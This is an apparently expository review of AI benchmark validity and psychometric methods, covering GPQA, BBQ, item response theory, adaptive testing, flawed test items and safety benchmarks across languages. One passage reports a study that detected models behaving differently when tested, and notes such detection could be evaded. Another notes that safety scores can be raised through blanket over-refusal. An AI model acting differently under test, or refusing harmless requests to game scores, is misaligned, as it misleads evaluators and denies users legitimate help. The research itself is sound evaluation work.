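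The evidence mostly supports the narrowest claim, that a model can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions, and the 31-point gap between experts and other skilled people shows that answering them takes specialist knowledge. The original paper did not show that the questions cover each science evenly, or that a high scorer would also do well on other science tests. Researchers could settle the first point by mapping the questions onto subfields, and the second by running the same models on tests in other formats.

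A broader claim is that the model can answer graduate-level questions across the specialized sciences. GPQA leaves out medicine and engineering, and its multiple-choice format lets a model recognize an answer it could not have produced. To support this claim, testers would need to add other fields and open-ended questions. They should also give models real graduate exams and check whether GPQA scores predict the results.

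The third claim, that the model has general reasoning ability, is largely unsupported. The questions require some reasoning, but a model might have memorized similar ones. The gap between experts' and non-experts' scores adds little support, since both groups may reason equally well and differ only in what they know. Testers could compare GPQA scores with results on logic puzzles, law-school admission tests and philosophical arguments. To separate reasoning from recall, they could also use factor analysis, a statistical method that identifies groups of questions on which the same models succeed.

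In the paper's assessment, the gap between AI and human experts protected against premature claims of AI superiority, though the authors noted that models were improving quickly on GPQA. This protection will disappear once models match the experts, which is when developers have the most reason to make the broadest claim.

ImageNet, another of the paper's case studies, has much stronger evidence of criterion validity. Over several years, researchers found that models with higher ImageNet scores also tended to do better on other image datasets after further training. This supports the claim that ImageNet measures how well a model learns generally useful visual features. Other teams produced most of that evidence in later studies, and GPQA could gain support in the same way.

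### The policy brief and the EU AI Act

In September 2025 four of the authors, including Koyejo, rewrote the argument for policymakers in a Stanford policy brief, *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025). They reduced the procedure to three questions: what exactly is the claim, what did the developer test, and do the two match? They recommended requiring developers to state which claims their tests support, and why, before anyone deploys their AI systems in critical fields such as healthcare.

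Such a statement would be easy to write, but someone would have to check it. The original paper suggests that developers, domain experts and outside auditors review it together, and that they require stronger evidence when the potential harm is greater. For example, a claim about a model's reasoning would need independent replication if the model were used to triage emergency patients, but much less evidence if it were used to play puzzle games.

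Both the paper and the brief cite Article 51 of the EU AI Act, which lists benchmarks among the tools for deciding whether a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities". A model that has them is classed as posing systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties. High-impact capability is a construct, so under the paper's procedure a benchmark used for this purpose needs evidence of construct validity. Without it, regulators could overlook a dangerous model or burden a harmless one. The brief goes too far in stating that the article "already uses benchmark performance to classify AI risk levels". The article also presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has high-impact capabilities, so a model can fall under the rules without being tested. That threshold needs validating too, since the amount of computation is only a proxy for risk.

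In the brief, Salaudeen and colleagues also contradict the paper on GPQA, crediting the benchmark with "demonstrating generalization to other external graduate-level assessments". In the paper, they and their coauthors had written that nobody had compared GPQA with other multiple-choice science tests, so its generalizability "remains unverified". The authors acknowledge that their ratings are subjective, and this discrepancy shows how easily such a judgment can change. Having several people rate the same claims independently would show how much the ratings depend on the rater.

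### Starting from the concept instead

In *Position*, whose subtitle includes the phrase "a social science measurement challenge" to describe AI evaluation, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) propose starting earlier, by defining the concept. They argue that machine learning researchers often jump from a vague idea straight to a set of questions. In their view, testers should narrow the idea to an explicit definition and specify what they would observe if it applied before building the test, running it and examining the validity of the results.

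Their main example is text that demeans social groups. A tester chooses the groups, such as women and people with disabilities, then lists linguistic patterns that demean them, such as comparing a group to animals. The tester then decides who will count these patterns in a system's output, and how. Because the definition is in plain words, people with disabilities can object that it omits a pattern they find demeaning, such as being called "inspirational". This objection would be harder to raise if the definition were only implicit in a scoring program.

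An explicit definition also helps explain why tests give different results. Wallach and colleagues point out that MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, is meant to measure "problem-solving abilities", while FrontierMath is meant to show AI's potential contribution to mathematical research. If the two rank models differently, one of them may be a poor test, or both may be good tests of different things.

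Salaudeen, Reuel and their coauthors agree that definitions matter, and Wang worked on both papers. But they argue that nobody can build a new test for every claim, and that the people making a claim often didn't design the test. A hospital can't redesign GPQA, for example, but it can ask which claims a GPQA score supports. Koyejo said in his talk that the framework works in both directions, from a claim to the evidence it needs or from an existing measurement to the claims it allows.

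The better starting point depends largely on whether a test already exists. For a new safety benchmark, defining what it should measure first can prevent years of confusion over what the scores mean. When a score already exists and the claim is about something measurable, the claim-centered procedure is faster and may not need an agreed definition. Claims about reasoning or safety need a definition under either approach.

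### A review of 445 benchmarks

For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how often benchmark developers produce this kind of evidence. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced suitable language-model benchmarks. Most of these papers (78.2%) defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions concerned contested ideas such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, although the reviewers counted even weak evidence, such as an author's suggestion that a design captured users' intentions better. Only 35.2% compared the benchmark with others for similar abilities, which is the first step in checking convergent validity.

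Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, although on a benchmark the size of GPQA a two-point lead may be due to luck. Bean and colleagues also use AIME, a mathematics competition, to illustrate a problem with reusing human exams. AIME forbids calculators, so its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with. A model's AIME score therefore would not predict how well it handles larger numbers, which language models struggle with.

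These percentages are inexact. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The reviewers had a detailed codebook and mostly recorded what each paper contained. Rating whether evidence is "reasonable" requires more judgment, so agreement on the GPQA ratings could well be lower. The review is still good evidence that the gap between tests and claims extends far beyond GPQA, because even by a generous count, nearly half the papers give no evidence of construct validity.

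### The missing map of abilities

Claims about constructs are harder to validate. Cronbach and Meehl proposed that a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, a map of how constructs relate to one another and to observations. In the network behind the Wechsler intelligence test, for example, arithmetic scores indicate working memory, visual pattern scores indicate fluid reasoning, and both abilities are linked to general intelligence. Psychologists can test the network by checking whether the scores correlate as it predicts.

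Researchers have not agreed on a map for AI, and the human one may not apply. Salaudeen, Reuel and their coauthors acknowledge this but leave building a map to others. Their procedure therefore requires evidence that nobody can yet fully supply for claims about reasoning. It can show that such a claim is premature, but not how to complete the case for it. Drawing the map also risks circularity, because researchers need good tests to draw it and need the map to tell which tests are good. The way out is to improve both gradually, as with early thermometers.

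Desai, Truong and colleagues, including Koyejo, Wallach and Wang, took a first step toward checking the parts of such a map in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026). They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. If the labels are sound, the rankings from two reasoning benchmarks should be more similar to each other than either is to the ranking from a knowledge benchmark.

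Benchmarks for different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed as closely as benchmarks for the same capability. Safety benchmarks that shared a label often agreed only weakly. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format agreed more closely than benchmarks for the same concept. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report when they release a commercial model.

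The results on capabilities do not prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing in AI. Children's height and vocabulary are different things, but they correlate strongly in a group aged two to twelve because both increase with age. Model size may have a similar effect here, since the open models in this study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters and larger models tend to be better at most things. Comparing models of similar size and training would better test whether the labels refer to different abilities. On safety, Desai and colleagues note that two benchmarks may disagree because they define a concept in different but equally legitimate ways. The weak correlations are still a reason not to treat a score on one safety benchmark as a measure of safety in general.

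### What an Olympiad score shows

*Measurement to Meaning* opens with a model that accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high school students. The authors consider this reasonable evidence that the model can also solve linear algebra problems from a textbook, but weak evidence that it has reached "human-expert-level mathematical reasoning". They argue that human reasoning also includes common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking. But that objection addresses a claim about reasoning in general, which is broader than the claim about mathematics they set out to examine. A more relevant objection is that Olympiad problems are short and have known solutions, while research mathematicians work for months on problems that may have none.

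Since the paper appeared, AI systems have achieved perfect Olympiad scores and solved major open problems in mathematics. Their proofs are strong evidence that the best systems can do mathematics at an expert level, and much more direct evidence than an exam result. The models could not have memorized the solutions, because none existed, and proving new theorems is a large part of what expert mathematicians do. If a new model had a perfect Olympiad score and no other record, a buyer could expect it to solve textbook problems but would still not know whether it could do research.

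## 2025 to 2026: statistical models of ability and the audit of test questions

After matching a claim to a benchmark, a tester still needs to know how many of the benchmark's questions to ask and whether those questions are sound. Psychometricians worked on both problems for human exams long before language models existed. In 2025, Koyejo and Sang Truong, a doctoral student in his lab, began applying psychometric methods to AI. The main one is item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate a test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of answers.

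### The Rasch model

In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale, usually with the average test-taker at zero. For each of three items, the table shows a language model's chance of answering correctly at ability 1 and how that chance would change if its ability rose to 1.5.

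| Item difficulty | P(right) at ability 1 | P(right) at ability 1.5 | Information at ability 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

The middle item gives the most information about the model's ability. The extra half point of ability raises the chance of success by 12 percentage points on that item, compared with 9 on the easy item and 6 on the hard one. But an answer is also noisier when the chance of success is even, so the last column shows the Fisher information, which is the square of the curve's slope divided by the variance of the answer. Under the Rasch model, the slope and variance both equal P(1 − P), so the Fisher information does too, and it peaks when P is one half.

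Information adds up over items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. *Efficiency*, a chapter of Truong and Koyejo's 2026 textbook, lists a standard error of 0.3 as a common point to stop testing. Reaching it takes 45 items of difficulty 1 or 106 items of difficulty 3.

The model also makes scores comparable when two systems answer different questions. A system that gets 73% on items of difficulty 0 and another that gets 50% on items of difficulty 1 have the same ability, though ranking them by raw average would put the first well ahead. This would help hospitals that test systems on private records they cannot share.

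### Adaptive testing

An adaptive test chooses each question based on the answers so far. The tester starts with a rough estimate of a model's ability, asks the question that is most informative at that level, updates the estimate, and repeats until the estimate is precise enough or the budget runs out.

To do this, the tester must already know how hard each question is, which normally requires running many models on every question. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) instead predicted difficulty from a question's wording. They used an open language model to turn each question into a list of 4,096 numbers, then fitted a linear formula to predict difficulty from those numbers. Their data came from HELM, Stanford's costly benchmark collection, and covered 22 datasets, 172 models and 217,268 questions. The predicted difficulties accounted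 for the models' answers about as well as difficulties estimated directly. Koyejo was the last author and listed Virtue AI among his affiliations. Truong had begun the work as an intern there.

In a simulation with 200 artificial test-takers, adaptive selection needed 53% fewer questions than random selection on average, and up to 86% fewer, to reach a reliability of 95%. This was the best case for the method, because the artificial test-takers obeyed the Rasch model on which it is built. In a Stanford blog post of the same title, Truong, Tu and colleagues also tested a real model, Llama 3.1 8B, which they had kept out of the calibration. On a dataset of online comments, adaptive selection estimated its ability more accurately than random selection did over the first 200 questions. They also built adaptive testing into HELM and published the question difficulties for all 22 datasets, so other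 testers can skip the calibration.

Another of the paper's results is weaker than it looks. The researchers used a model's answers to 50 questions to predict which of 50 other questions it would get right. Ability estimates separated right from wrong answers fairly well, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the average score got 0.5. An average score gives the same prediction for every question, so it could not have beaten chance. A fairer baseline would have combined the average score with each question's known failure rate.

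The paper also shows how the method could track a product over time, using four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark. It dates version 0125 to January 2023 and concludes that safety rose until June and then fell, but OpenAI released that version in January 2024. In the correct order, the ability estimates are 0.79, 0.99, 0.02 and −0.63, so the model became less safe by this measure in each of the last two updates.

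### The 99.9% saving

The textbook's closing chapter, *Conclusion*, reports a much larger reduction in the number of questions. It says Truong and colleagues showed that 50 adaptively chosen questions can match the decisions reached with thousands, "a 99.9% reduction in the query budget". The figure comes from *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026), on which Koyejo is again the last author. They studied how to choose among 25 mixtures of training data by testing small models and extrapolating to a larger one. They used 6,612 saved versions of models and ten benchmarks with 37,682 questions in total.

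The budget was 50 questions *per benchmark*, or 500 of the 37,682 questions in all ten, a reduction of 98.7%. The published figure comes from dividing the budget for one benchmark by the number of questions in all ten. It also leaves out calibration, for which the researchers used the answers of models trained on five of the 25 mixtures. If those models answered every question, the reduction over the whole experiment was about 79%. Later users of the same benchmarks would not have to repeat the calibration, so their reduction would be closer to 98.7%.

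The method matched the best conventional forecast on three benchmarks and beat it on four. On the other three (BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande) it found no usable trend, because nearly all their questions are about equally hard and an adaptive test has little range of difficulty to choose from.

The gains on the other benchmarks came partly from a change of metric that follows Koyejo's earlier work on emergence. The researchers used the probability that a model gave to the correct option instead of recording its answer as right or wrong. Ability estimated this way rose linearly with the logarithm of computing power.

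Truong and Koyejo infer from the 99.9% figure that most of the computation now used for evaluation is wasted on uninformative items. That holds if the only aim is to place a model on a scale. But a hospital may also want to know whether the model fails on pediatric doses, and an adaptive test could skip all the pediatric questions because they add little information about overall ability. The shorter test would then have weaker content validity, even if it estimates ability just as precisely.

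### Finding faulty questions

The same statistics can expose bad questions. In one question from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, four girls raise $750, $430, $700 and $300 for a carnival. The total is $2,180, but the answer key says $2,280, so a model can be marked correct only if it makes a mistake. Across many models, success on this question will therefore tend to go with failure on others.

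Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, turned this into a search method. They start from the common practice of reporting one average score per benchmark. If that average really contains everything the answers reveal about ability, the Rasch model must hold, and it follows that no two items should correlate negatively. The researchers flag items that break the pattern on any of three measures:

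- the item's average correlation with each other item, adjusted for the fact that answers are only right or wrong (the tetrachoric correlation);
- its scalability, which compares its links to the other items with what chance would produce;
- its correlation with the total score.

They used the first measure to pick the 50 most suspicious items in each of nine benchmarks, and experts then read them. Two licensed medical professionals checked the medical questions, a native speaker checked the Thai exam, and a psychologist who specializes in math assessment checked the math. On the benchmark where the measure worked best, 42 of the 50 flagged items had real flaws, which is the 84% in the paper's abstract. Some items had wrong keys or ambiguous wording. Others revealed faults in the grading software, which accepted "$7" for the price of some popsicles but rejected "$7.00".

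Stanford HAI's press account, *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025), misreports both of the paper's main numbers. It presents 84% as the precision across all nine benchmarks, but that is the highest precision for any one of them. It also reports that the team searched thousands of benchmarks and found as many as one in twenty invalid, when the unit should be questions. The paper covers nine benchmarks, and its 5% figure is an estimate by Vendrow and colleagues of the share of invalid questions in GSM8K.

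Even for GSM8K, the share of flawed questions depends on what counts as a flaw. In their experiment, Truong and colleagues used Vendrow's annotations to label 88 of 997 questions invalid, almost 9%. When they reviewed the first 100 questions and also counted grading errors, about 30% were invalid, nearly all because of the grader. This also affects how to interpret the 84%, since a reviewer who picked GSM8K questions at random would already find many flaws. A few flawed questions can still change a ranking. After Vendrow's team revised GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place.

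The method can also flag good questions. If a benchmark tests two different skills, a sound question that needs the rarer skill may correlate negatively with the rest. Deleting such questions would improve the statistics but narrow what the benchmark tests, so human review is essential. Koyejo told Stanford HAI that the reaction from benchmark makers had been "mixed", with most agreeing that measurement should be more reliable but many reluctant to commit to continuous upkeep.

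### The textbook and its account of validity

Two months later, Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) reported on a workshop that Koyejo had organized with Olawale Salaudeen, Angelina Wang and others. Koyejo said AI needed a measurement science like those in physics and the study of learning, and added, "Right now, it simply doesn't exist." He wanted the field to infer underlying traits from patterns across many tests, as psychology had done. When participants moved around the room to show how far they agreed with provocative statements about AI, there was almost no consensus on what "reasoning" means in a machine or whether machines have it.

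Koyejo's remark fits the concepts much better than the statistics, where it is too strong because his own group had been publishing usable tools for a year. In *AI Measurement Science*, a free online textbook written for a Stanford course, Truong and Koyejo (2026) treat evaluation as inference, in which a tester uses observed answers to estimate a property that nobody can observe. They regard reliability as largely solved because good methods exist for measuring and improving it. They call validity "the hard part" because no statistical procedure can show on its own that a test measures the property it is named for.

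The textbook sets a stricter standard for validity than *Measurement to Meaning*, which Koyejo had co-written a year earlier. Its "existence-and-causation condition" requires that the attribute exist and cause the scores, much like Borsboom's definition, which the 2025 paper had rejected. If a benchmark predicts which models will draft contracts well, the 2025 framework allows a law firm to rely on that prediction without settling whether "legal reasoning" is a real property of the models. Under the textbook's condition, the benchmark is a valid measure of legal reasoning only if that property exists and causes the models' scores.

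In practice the two accounts differ less. Truong and Koyejo concede that the data alone cannot reveal the causal structure, because different structures can produce the same answers. Scores on law and logic might rise together because one ability drives both, or because training on logic helps with law. Truong and Koyejo therefore ask testers to gather the same five kinds of evidence as the 2025 paper and to weigh all of it in a single judgment, which psychometricians call the unitary view. The stricter condition defines what the evidence is meant to show, but not how much is enough. The 2025 version is more useful to a buyer with a narrow, checkable need, and the textbook's version is more useful to anyone who wants to say that a model *has* an ability.

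Truong and Koyejo say in the book's list of open problems that the field has no settled definition of reasoning, no general theory for scoring open-ended answers and no secure way to keep test questions out of training data. More patience alone would not solve these problems, which suggests that the challenge is partly technical. The book nevertheless ends by calling the challenge "not technical but cultural", meaning that AI researchers have prized speed over rigor.

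### Borrowing from human tests

Salaudeen, one of the workshop's organizers, raised a more basic objection. He told Stanford HAI that the traits behind an AI model's behavior may well differ greatly from those behind a person's, and he warned against imposing human traits on models without a scientific basis. If he is right, methods that psychologists developed for people could give precise estimates of a trait that nobody has identified.

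The textbook responds that the Rasch model and related models make no assumptions specific to humans. They describe right and wrong answers to items of varying difficulty, and they fit AI benchmark data well. This defends the mathematics fairly, but a good fit doesn't show what the estimated ability is. Truong and colleagues themselves suggested in 2025 that it might reflect how closely a model matches the internet text it was trained on, which is not how anyone would interpret a student's exam result. "Difficult" questions would then be those unlike anything in that text.

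Human exams draw on thousands of varied test-takers, while a typical benchmark has answers from fewer than 100 models, many of them trained on similar data. In the faulty-items study, detection improved as the researchers added models from more companies, and they recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations. The probabilities available from language models partly make up for the small number of test-takers. In the 2026 simulations, two test-takers who supplied probabilities were enough to recover the items' difficulties under the Rasch model, compared with at least 64 who gave only right-or-wrong answers.

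### What safety tests measure

For a safety benchmark, the "ability" is usually a tendency to refuse. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted these statistical models to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. The team, which included two researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, rejected the Rasch model on all eight because some items separated safer from less safe language models much more sharply than others. They instead used a version that gives each item its own sharpness, called discrimination. Truong and colleagues had found no benefit from that version in 2025, which they put down to having too few language models.

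A single safety ability explained only 47% of the variation between models, while three abilities (strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and the handling of harm that depends on context) explained 77%. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether a model answers harmless requests that sound dangerous (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). A developer could therefore raise a model's scores on several safety benchmarks by making it refuse more requests, whether harmful or not.

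About ten adaptively chosen items were also enough to recover the full score on several safety benchmarks, a reduction of 97% to 99%, not counting calibration. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports similar reductions on some of six safety benchmarks, and smaller ones where the items were more alike. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also looked for models that behave differently when they are being tested. They instructed models to be extra cautious on only some of the questions, which makes the models pass hard items and fail easy ones. Their check caught at least 80% of these cases while wrongly flagging 10% of normal models. It could miss a model that hid its behavior without producing this pattern.

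### Safety across languages

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) used the method to find out why a model refuses a dangerous request in one language and grants it in another. Max Zhang and Ameen Patel led the work, with Truong and Koyejo as equal senior authors. Their statistical model splits each failure into the system's general safety, its weakness in a given language, the difficulty of the prompt, the difficulty of the language, and a remainder specific to that prompt in that language. They sent 315 prompts in ten languages to 61 configurations of commercial models, ten times each, and collected 1.9 million responses.

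Earlier research had led them to expect the worst results in languages with little training data, such as Swahili and Javanese. GPT models often fit that pattern. But 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English, including every version of xAI's Grok, which gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Incomprehension explained little of this, since correcting for it changed Grok's rates by less than one percentage point. The count of 22 makes the reversal look more widespread than it is, because each model appears at up to four randomness settings, and Grok's 16 configurations amount to about four models. The reversal also appeared in a second dataset, in 22 of 53 configurations.

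Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the prompt-specific remainder, though it accounted for some extreme cases. One translation had turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", which is a harmless request that a model can safely help with. Searching for large remainders is therefore another way to find faulty items.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety is mostly one-dimensional, which seems to contradict the British study, largely because the two studies used different questions. Zhang's main dataset consists of prompts meant to be harmful, so it measures mainly refusal, while the British study included truthfulness and excessive refusal. But 45 of the 315 prompts looked mostly harmless to an AI rater, and a model that sensibly answered them could lose points for safety. The statistical model predicted answers well in a language it had not seen, but for an unseen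 family of models, a simple table of past failure rates for each prompt and language did better (0.863 against 0.834, on the same scale where 0.5 is chance). This limit matters to anyone testing a new product.

### Bias or reading comprehension?

In September 2026, a Taiwanese news report, *AI 評測標準恐不準確 史丹佛大學指現行方法存隱憂* (林, 2026), described Stanford research showing that the bias test BBQ comes closer to measuring reading comprehension than bias. The description matches the study of 56 benchmarks by Desai and colleagues, although they compared BBQ with reasoning benchmarks.

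The news report explains how this can happen. Some BBQ questions deliberately leave out information. One might mention an old man and a young man in a bank and ask which of them forgot his password. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model that recognizes the missing information will choose that answer and look fair, while an unprejudiced model that overlooks it and guesses may look biased. As models get better at reading, their BBQ scores will rise whether or not their prejudices change.

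Desai and colleagues note that in 2023 Burnell and colleagues, using a different statistical method, had already found that BBQ groups with reasoning tests. Two analyses have now found this, so a company that reports only BBQ accuracy has given weak evidence about bias.

### Agents

All these methods assume that a model gives a single answer to each question and that, for a given level of ability, its success on one item is independent of its success on any other. AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks in many steps, break both assumptions. Truong and Koyejo ask what would count as an "item" for an agent.

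If an agent booking a trip in ten steps enters the wrong month at the start, the flight, hotel and car will all be wrong. Counting the steps as ten well-matched items would give a standard error of 0.63 for the agent's ability. But if the first step decides the rest, the tester has learned only as much as from one item, and the standard error is 2. Treating the whole trip as a single item avoids this false precision, but then a benchmark of 100 long, expensive tasks yields only 100 right-or-wrong answers per run. A second run may also give different results, because a website has changed or the agent has made a different choice early on. The textbook leaves the problem open and lists it as one of the hardest of its ten student projects.
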